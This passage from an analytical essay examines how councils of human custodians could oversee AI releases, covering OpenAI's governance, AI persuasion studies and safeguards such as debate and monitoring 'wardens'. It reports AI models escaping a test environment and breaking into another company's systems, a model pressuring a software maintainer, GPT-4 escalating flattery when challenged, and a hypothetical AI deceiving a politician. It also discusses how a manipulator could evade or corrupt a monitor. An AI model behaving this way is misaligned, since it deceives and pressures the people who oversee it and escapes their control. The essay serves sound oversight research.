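Anthropic's trustees can influence the release of an AI model only through the directors they choose, whereas OpenAI's custodian, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, can stop a release directly. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, under the foundation's control. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a new product.

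The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block OpenAI's restructuring, and they used that leverage to obtain conditions. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the corporation's board. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* adds that the foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. The foundation's board members meet the offices of both attorneys general twice a year, and the corporation's senior staff meet them every quarter. The attorneys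 general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for information had also caused delays, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June and advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these warnings. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no sign that it has its own staff. A custodian who depends on the company for information can be loyal to the mission and still approve things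 its founders would have refused.

By September, with about a month left before Delaware's deadline, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had meanwhile added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025 had already called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because the nonprofit had never been known to impose its values on the business. The two formal delays are evidence against that, though OpenAI has not explained what they were for.

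The wording also leaves room for drift. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue, and both the committee's power and the directors' duty to ignore profit depend on the answer. If the company classed a decision to train a risky model as a research matter, it could narrow the custodian's authority without changing the wording. OpenAI's safety rules may be drifting in a similar way. Its Preparedness Framework provides for outside experts to test its models. A newer document from May 2026, written to comply with California and EU rules, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework remains in force, but the company faces legal penalties in California only for breaking the newer one.

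The attorneys general are better placed than most overseers because they have written conditions and a right to sue. But the Barnes case shows that an attorney general can side with the people he supervises, and that outsiders may then be unable to challenge them in court. Both attorneys general who oversee OpenAI hold elected office, so enforcement over the coming decades depends on successors who did not negotiate the conditions and may have other priorities.

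### Remedies that make capture easier

A founder has several remedies for drift that are less drastic than handing the job to AI systems whose values are supposed to stay fixed. Most of these remedies also affect the risk of capture.

| Remedy | Effect on drift | Effect on capture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Members leave before their views move far | Easier, because seats open more often |
| Staggered seats | Little, because each year's body resembles the last | Harder, if members are also hard to remove |
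| Written reasons | Outsiders can compare each decision with the founding text | Easier if members sign them, because a briber can see who did what |
| Outside appointment | Incumbents no longer choose their successors | Easier if one outsider fills every seat |
| Sunset and renewal | Somebody must openly reconsider the arrangement | Easier for whoever controls the renewal |

The conflict between limiting drift and limiting one president's influence over the court is sharpest for fixed terms, because no single length does both while one person makes all the appointments. The justices in the drift study served about 21 years on average. At that rate, a president with eight years in office fills three or four of nine seats. If justices served ten years, most would leave before or soon after they drifted, but the same president would fill about seven seats. If they served 18 years, the president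 would fill four, one short of a majority, but 23 of the 26 justices had already moved significantly from their first-term positions by their tenth term.

Dividing the appointments among several outside bodies would ease this conflict, because no single body could fill a majority of the seats, however short the terms. The bodies should have little in common. Barnes relied on one university, and when it agreed to a smaller role, no other appointing body could object.

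Custodians should give written reasons more often. If they must explain how a decision serves the founding purpose, and not just how it resembles their last decision, they will find it harder to use one exception to justify the next. A council can explain its decision to the public in a single unsigned opinion, without revealing to a briber how each member voted.

A sunset clause is safest when it applies to the custodians' mandates rather than to the commitment, because opponents can end a commitment that lapses by default simply by blocking its renewal. If only the mandates lapse, the commitment stays in force while the appointing bodies decide whom to appoint next. If those bodies can't agree, the council can't release anything until they do.

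## What AI persuasion can do to a small body

Shorter terms and written reasons can slow drift, but they don't stop someone from talking loyal, independent custodians into a mistake. Targeted persuasion needs no bribe, threat or vacancy, and it works differently on a council than on an electorate. A campaign that moves public opinion by two points may decide a close election, even if the campaigners never learn which voters they moved. Someone who must persuade five particular custodians gains little from a small shift in average opinion, but can read everything each of them has written, learn whom they trust, and try again after a refusal.

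Suppose each attempt has a probability p of convincing a custodian, however the earlier attempts went. The chance that at least one of t attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

If p is 0.02 and t is 50, the chance is about 64%. At one attempt a week, 50 attempts take less than a year. If all five custodians must agree, and anyone who is convinced stays convinced, the chance of convincing all five is about 10% after 50 attempts on each and about 49% after 100.

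These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Later attempts may be less likely to succeed if custodians learn to distrust the persuader, or more likely if the persuader learns what works on them. Some custodians may be impossible to convince, no matter how many times the persuader tries.

| What happens over 50 attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
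| Every attempt has a 2% chance | 64% |
| One custodian in 50 gives way at once, and the others never do | 2% |
| Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 18% |
| Each failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance | 90% |

The first attempt has a 2% chance of success in every row, so an experiment with one conversation per person can't distinguish these cases.

### Does the tenth attempt work as well as the first?

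*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated persuasion within a single session. The researchers recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 answered ten two-choice quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

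Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, which quiz takers accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% from humans. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. The experiment did not measure how long any false belief lasted.

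Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mostly because quiz takers became less willing to accept its wrong answers. After confidently rejecting one of its false arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no such drop. DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern as Claude, so for both models, failed attempts made later ones harder.

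But a custodian can only learn to distrust a persuader they recognize, and one who returns under another name, or through another person, may start afresh. A persuader could also test arguments privately before using them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a system that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale, although it helped the leading companies' models much less. The person in the conversation never saw the rejected replies, so they could not learn from them.

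### What makes AI persuasive

The same researchers ran the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them about 12 points further towards its side than a control group. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

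The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers just told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than just telling it to be persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

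Information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average, but I would not count on a persuader gaining so little from studying each custodian. The models had only each person's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts about their background and politics, while a judge or central banker may have decades of speeches and votes on record. The evidence on personalization also conflicts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

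Newer experiments compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Some debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

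| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell how much their partner had made up. A council could reduce AI's advantage by limiting the length of submissions and taking time over them, but custodians would still have to check which claims were true.

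These averages do not directly give a custodian's chance of changing a vote. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. The 48% figure is far above the 2% in the worked example, but many participants probably had no firm view on the policy. Custodians who had studied an issue for years should be harder to persuade, though nobody has measured by how much.

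When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. If a council waited that long before a confirming vote, much of the persuasion might fade, provided the persuader could not reach the custodians in the meantime.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But the charity already had the money from the first decision, and an irreversible step would likewise stand after the change of mind behind it faded.

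### Experts, officials and groups

Professionals who check an AI's work may face more persuasion when they challenge it. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Dylan Walsh, describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Across 4,339 prompts, many of them requests to explain or justify an answer, the researchers found that GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation harder the more a consultant challenged it. It first added statistics, then apologies and flattery, and then a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

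*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244 consultants, so the 72 were apparently those who tried to check the answers. Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is not obviously wrong. The findings also mainly concern what GPT-4 wrote, not how often consultants gave in or whether they stayed convinced. The study is a good reason not to let a custodian test an AI's argument only by questioning the same AI, but it provides no effect size for the formula.

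Judges and senior officials are mostly missing from this research. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026), which studies how arguments sway AI models acting as judges, notes that most comparisons with humans have used paid survey participants. It leaves the comparison with real judges and senior lawyers to future work. Expertise may help, since AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 experiments was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, though they were still members of the public.

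Some of the early research on longer exposure is worrying. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. A custodian who used such a system every day might come to trust it and tell it things it could use in future arguments. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a dataset of people discussing one topic with an AI over four weeks, created partly because so many earlier studies had measured a single conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the shifts in moral judgement lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people, with an average age of 23, completed the follow-up.

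A custodian's vote is also an action, and attitudes may not predict actions well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In one of its experiments, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act.

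None of these experiments tested a persuader on a group that discusses its decision. Discussion could help, because one member may spot a false claim that the others missed, but it could also lead a convinced custodian to repeat the argument to colleagues who trust them. The 2026 experiments used strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

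### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The experiments cannot show what a much more capable AI could do. They tested existing systems, mostly in short text conversations with volunteers who had little at stake. Under those conditions, AI beat the best human persuaders by a few points. That result does not show that AI is close to a limit on how persuasive it can be, or that it could convince anyone of anything.

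Some findings suggest that AI persuasion has a low ceiling. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and the leading companies' larger models were not reliably more persuasive than their smaller ones. Bocconi University describes similar evidence for single written messages, where small models could already match humans. A reader replying to the post *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading other people has long mattered for human reproduction.

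*Levels of superpersuasion* argues more generally that intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow channel. A brilliant chess program with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that can only send text may be similarly handicapped. The post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no ten words could make him kill himself. Its author would be surprised if AI could persuade people better than history's most charismatic leaders could if they tailored their message to each of a great many people.

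Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a more hopeful version of the argument. If AI persuades by supplying facts, its power to change beliefs is limited by what can reasonably be claimed about reality. This is less reassuring because participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

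People who think AI could become extremely persuasive tend to imagine a trusted adviser, while sceptics imagine a salesman. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that has given a politician excellent advice for months, and ignoring it once cost the state $40 million. When the AI falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal, the politician has no special reason to doubt this claim more than earlier surprising claims that proved true. The AI may not even need to lie, because it can present evidence selectively. *Slightly super persuasion will do* adds that an AI would need to win over only a few powerful people, and that some humans have taken over whole countries without superhuman abilities.

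The two sides are partly answering different questions. Caplan may well be right about ten words, and a trusted adviser may still be able to mislead a politician over several months. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners generally can't talk their way out of prison. But guards have no authority to release them, and prisoners regularly persuade the parole boards that do, sometimes wrongly. A council guarding a long reflection is more like a parole board. Its members expect to approve a release eventually, so a persuader only has to convince them that the time has come, which could be possible even if the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low.

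### Staff, family and the press

An AI may be able to persuade a custodian without speaking to them directly. The politician in the story also hears about the aide from a chief of staff, a think tank's report and angry letters from constituents. The same AI has shaped all of these, though they seem to be separate sources. When the politician asks the AI for the case against its claim, it gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

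Keeping AI advisers away from the custodians would not keep AI's arguments away from them, because the arguments could still reach them through people they rely on. Custodians depend on clerks to summarize documents, and on friends and family for advice they would not ask of a stranger. A spouse persuaded by an AI would be sincere, and could be more convincing than any AI. Another reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable AI whose human admirers befriend a politician who avoids computers.

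Persuasion that moves the public only slightly can still affect a small body. The Bocconi article notes that a five-point swing across millions of voters can decide an election, and the winners may appoint the next custodians. A persuader could also turn newspapers and voters against members who refuse to give way. An AI may try pressure without being told to. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) reports that a model under test in July 2026 put unsanctioned pressure on a software maintainer, although no real-world harm resulted.

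Indirect persuasion has weaknesses too. Each person in the chain may garble the message, lose interest or report what is going on. *Slightly super persuasion will do* cites a friend of its author, who argues that society, unlike a computer, notices strange events and pushes back. Competing AIs might also expose one another's lies, but only if they are disposed to and someone has put them in a position to do so.

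### Persuading custodians to refuse

Some persuaders will want a commitment to outlive its purpose. A government that benefits from a ban on new technology has a reason to keep the ban in place, and under a unanimity rule it needs to convince only one custodian. It also has an easier case to make, because there will always be more evidence to wait for, and it can argue that the council should wait without showing that a step is wrong.

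Fading effects are a bigger problem for this persuader, who has to win every vote. But anyone with regular access to a custodian can repeat the argument before each vote.

Fear of persuasion can also cause a false refusal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses stubbornness against persuasion alongside super-persuasion, and suggests that AI could uncover truths as disruptive as heliocentrism or evolution. Custodians who believe that AI can make anything sound convincing may reject such a truth because an AI argued for it. An opponent of release could encourage this by adding obvious lies to the honest case for release, so that the custodians distrust the whole case.

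The quiz is somewhat reassuring, because as people became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers, they did not become significantly less willing to accept its right ones. But they could check many of its arguments against what they already knew, which is much harder to do with a new moral claim. If Claude had argued for the truth half the time, its quiz takers would have got about 69% right on average, almost the same as people working alone. By ignoring it, they would have avoided a 15-point loss when it argued for a wrong answer, but missed a 12-point gain when it argued for the right one. Custodians who refuse to hear persuasive arguments make a similar trade, without knowing how many of those arguments are honest.

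## Shielding custodians from AI advisers and keeping them competent

Anything that informs custodians can also mislead them. Letting a council's members question an AI about a proposed step gives the AI a chance to persuade them, but forbidding the conversation may leave them voting on something they don't understand. Odysseus's crew could do their job with wax in their ears because they only had to row past an island, whereas the custodians of a long reflection would have to judge its conclusions after AI systems had done much of the reasoning.

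A council can also choose something between silence and unlimited conversation. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the most restrictive.

| Arrangement | What it blocks | What custodians lose | Who controls the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with AI | Direct persuasion | New arguments, and help in checking them | The guards and clerks who decide what may come in |
| Short answers in a fixed format | Rhetoric, flattery and threats | Reasons | Whoever sets the permitted questions |
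| Written summaries | Replies fitted to the listener's reactions | The chance to press a point | The author of the summary |
| Conversation with a protective adviser present | Manipulation that the adviser recognizes | Honest advice that it wrongly flags | Whoever builds and runs the adviser |
| Free conversation | Nothing | Unaided skill, over time | The developer of the AI |

Each arrangement gives somebody power over what custodians learn, and an interested party may find that person easier to capture than the council.

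### Full isolation

American courts occasionally sequester, or isolate, a whole jury. The jurors live in a hotel, and court officers escort them and censor their newspapers and television. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial lived this way for almost nine months in 1995. That April, most of the jurors staged a protest after the judge removed three of the deputies guarding them.

Guards can also influence the people they guard. In *Parker v. Gladden* (1966), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the bailiff who looked after a sequestered jury had told a juror that the defendant was a "wicked fellow" and guilty. Because the jurors were sequestered, the bailiff was one of the few outsiders they could talk to.

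It is hard to say whether sequestration improves verdicts. Judges mostly order it in notorious trials, so comparing those with ordinary trials would reveal little. New York used to require it for juries deliberating in serious criminal cases but dropped the rule in 2001.

A sequestered jury hears evidence only in a courtroom, where the other side can answer it. A council could similarly let custodians hear AI-written arguments only at hearings with an opponent present. But a jury is isolated for only weeks or months. Custodians would have to be isolated for decades, and they would know less and less about the society whose conclusions they had to judge.

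### Judging first and reading the argument later

Forensic scientists have a milder remedy, which is to change the order in which examiners receive information. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case years earlier. The examiners were told instead that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original judgement. Five people is a very small sample, but the prints were the same, so the false story is the most likely reason that four of the examiners departed from their earlier judgement.

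*Linear sequential unmasking*, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, guards against this. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner also records any later revisions, and is never shown information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

A custodian could do the same by writing down their judgement of a proposal, and what would change it, before reading the AI's case. If the AI then changed the custodian's mind, the record would show at which point. Custodians would lose little information this way, since they eventually see everything relevant. But people who have written down a view may be reluctant to abandon it, which would make false refusals more likely. The first judgement may also not be independent of AI. A fingerprint examiner can easily avoid hearing about a confession, but a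 custodian who grew up with AI advisers has already absorbed many of their views.

### Doctors who got used to AI

Free access to AI can make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% of 648 patients.

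The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, but the study was observational and its results have other possible explanations. The clinics' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. If the AI helped at all, something besides lost skill was probably lowering the rates, such as the workload or a healthier group of patients.

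If deskilling is real, council members who consulted AI every day and then voted without it would be voting with weakened judgement and no help. They would also find it harder than doctors to notice the decline, because a laboratory can confirm an adenoma but not a moral judgement. Aviation has a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Custodians could likewise decide some smaller cases unaided, though nobody has shown how much practice would be enough.

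### Short answers and summaries

A council could limit an AI's replies to "yes", "no" or a probability. Twenty yes-or-no answers can still form about a million patterns, but if the custodians have fixed the questions in advance, the AI can't use those patterns to flatter or frighten them. The AI can still lie, however, and a single false "yes" to "Can we undo this step?" could cause a false release.

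Custodians would therefore need some reason to trust an answer that comes without an explanation, such as the AI's good record on similar questions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how physicists tested AI on problems they had solved but never published, each of which takes a leading researcher about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. The physicists could check its answers because they already had the solutions, but nobody has solutions to the questions a long reflection is meant to settle. An AI with a reason to deceive the council could also answer every test question honestly and lie only about the one that mattered.

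Written summaries give custodians the reasons again. Custodians can read a summary slowly, check its facts and compare it with versions by other authors, and the author can't adjust the argument to their reactions. Limiting the length of summaries would also reduce AI's advantage over human persuaders. But a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the strongest objection, and a custodian who has read nothing else won't notice the omission. Two summaries by authors who want opposite outcomes would be safer than one by a supposedly neutral clerk.

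### Two advisers who argue with each other

Custodians can sometimes recognize a flaw they could not have found themselves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a method that relies on this, called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, an AI recommends a holiday in Bali, its opponent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh the passport problem without having thought of it. The paper warns that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, because a judge who welcomes arguments that confirm a prejudice would reward whichever AI supplied them.

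Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning GPT-4o. They questioned either two copies that argued opposite sides or one copy that argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

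The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against people who had started with the right answer. About half of them gave it up. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were overconfident after both kinds of session, especially when they felt most certain.

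A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The debate group had started ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve, but it also finished nine points higher. Combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to confident ones brought accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

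These gains are real but far too small for an irreversible decision. After a debate, individual judges were still wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Both debaters were copies of the same AI, so neither would point out a blind spot or hidden aim they shared. A council would therefore want debaters from different developers. Carro and colleagues add that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe typical arguments, not the most misleading ones an AI could find.

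Weaker AI systems could serve as judges instead, but debate did not reliably make them more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, lowering the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. With only five combinations tested, this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis.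 It suggests that before relying on a critic, a council should test whether the critic finds errors that custodians miss and whether custodians verify its claims.

More rounds of argument may not help much. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an additional rebuttal helped when the judge was weak, but its judges' verdicts were used to train the debaters over many debates, which is a different task from reaching one verdict.

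### A third party that listens in

A council could give each custodian a protective adviser instead of adding an opponent. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one such adviser, called a "warden". It is a second AI that reads a conversation as it happens and can privately warn the user, but it can't block anything.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI. They chose which candidate to hire, how much of their computer a coding assistant could read, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with high fees. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it monitored.

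The warden reduced manipulation by 45 percentage points in the investment task but by only 19 in the hiring task, where the result could be chance. It also raised false alarms, and honest AIs became 8.6 points less likely to bring users to the right decision. In one hiring conversation, the warden warned a user that an honest AI was raising doubts about the candidate the user preferred. This is a serious flaw, because raising doubts about a favoured conclusion is among the most useful things an adviser can do for a custodian.

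A warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a share m of a custodian's conversations are manipulative. At the experiment's average rates, the warden prevents 35.0 × m bad decisions per hundred conversations and spoils 8.6 × (1 − m) good ones. If both errors are equally harmful, the warden helps when m is above about 20%. If a false release is 20 times as harmful as a false refusal, it helps when m is above about 1.2%.

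Halving a persuader's success rate protects a custodian less if the persuader can try again. If each conversation independently had a 30.4% chance of success, the persuader would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The custodian might learn from the earlier warnings, but the experiment did not test that.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which AI systems played the users. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden's result is encouraging because a council might prefer a simpler system that outsiders have studied for years to the latest model. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and the harm to honest advisers was greater, at 14.8 points. Manipulation succeeded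 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed alert than when it could write full messages explaining what was wrong, but writing full messages also gives the warden more room to manipulate.

The manipulating AI's published instructions did not mention a warden, so it had little reason to write messages that would get past one. A real persuader would try to do so, or would try to corrupt the warden itself. A corrupted warden would be in the same position as the dishonest adviser in the story about the politician and the aide, because custodians would have come to trust it and it could speak privately to each of them. If one warden served the whole council, corrupting it could affect every custodian at once, which is a common-cause failure. Using several wardens from different developers would reduce this risk, and so would publishing their warnings after each vote so that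 outsiders could check them for bias.

### Answers that a computer can check

Custodians need less shielding when they can check an answer without trusting its source. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave five outside experts an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The AI wrote it for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so the AI could not have used persuasion to get a false step accepted.

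Experts still had to check whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in early November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were doing this. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal statement OpenAI first supplied fell slightly short of showing that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it was built on.

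While they worked, the experts controlled what everyone else could read. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that mathematicians were pressing them to publish, and that they hoped to release the Lean version the following week, with another 1,147 pages still unreleased. Three weeks later the committee released everything it still held, labelling each item as unassessed. It still favoured a short, fixed delay for checking, but concluded that the group applying the delay should not set the policy. Different people should likewise write and apply the rules on what custodians may read, because a clerk who did both could hide almost anything from them.

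There is no equivalent of Lean for moral conclusions. A computer could confirm that "humanity may take this step" follows from a list of premises, but the custodians would have to judge the premises. They would also have to decide whether words such as "harm" and "consent" meant the same in the formal argument as they do to the people affected. The physicists found a mismatch of this kind, between the formal statement and what it was supposed to describe. They had standard definitions to compare the statement with, but ethics has few that everyone accepts.

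Parts of a moral argument can still be checked. An AI might argue that a step is safe because people could reverse it within ten years, that surveys show support for it, and that it follows from principles the public already holds. Engineers could test the first claim, pollsters the second and logicians most of the third. A council could require every proposal to separate such claims from value judgements, so that it can concentrate on the judgements.

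It would get less help with those judgements. The debate and warden experiments all used tasks with right answers, or at least better ones, because researchers could not otherwise have counted mistakes. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to areas where no program can verify the result. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes distinguishing beneficial from harmful influence on people's views as a central challenge, and proposes a benchmark for it. Any such benchmark needs a standard of good influence, and people who reject the standard will have no reason to accept the scores.

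### Separating deliberation from competition

A council would need less protection if fewer people had a reason to manipulate it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed separating deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition for money, votes and territory. Rivals could pause their competition, but they would have to give up economic growth as well as war, because growth can also put one side ahead. Christiano instead proposes that each side delegate competition to AI systems that earn money and provide protection for it. People could then deliberate at their own pace and later tell the AIs how to use the resources the systems had gathered.

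The plan works only if the AIs reliably do what their owners intend. If they don't, the most competitive AI systems could shape what people value, which the plan is meant to prevent.

Persuasion is a problem for the plan even with reliable AIs, because people discover their mistakes by talking to others who disagree, and rivals can use the same conversations to mislead them. Christiano saw no clean solution, though groups could deliberate apart for a long time or agree early on not to use certain kinds of manipulation. A critic replied that if persuasion became powerful enough, small communities whose members trusted one another could still think well, but they couldn't share what they learned, because outsiders would have no way to tell an insight from an attempt to manipulate them.

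A shielded council could end up in the same position. It might correctly refuse a step but fail to convince a public that had spent years with AI advisers, or the public might have learned something true that the council would not listen to. Either side could still convince the other with a proof, because each could run its own checker. But a new moral idea usually spreads through conversation, stories and example, the channels a careful community would close first.

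Separation has another drawback, which Christiano acknowledged. Competition reduces some bad thinking, because groups that believe false things tend to lose to groups that don't. Sheltered groups could keep bad habits of reasoning indefinitely. Christiano guessed that poor deliberation might waste about 20% of the future's potential value in total, while the critic thought it was easily more than half. Neither had data, but if even the lower guess is right, the quality of deliberation is one of the most important things for a council to protect.

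### A council with shielded and advised members

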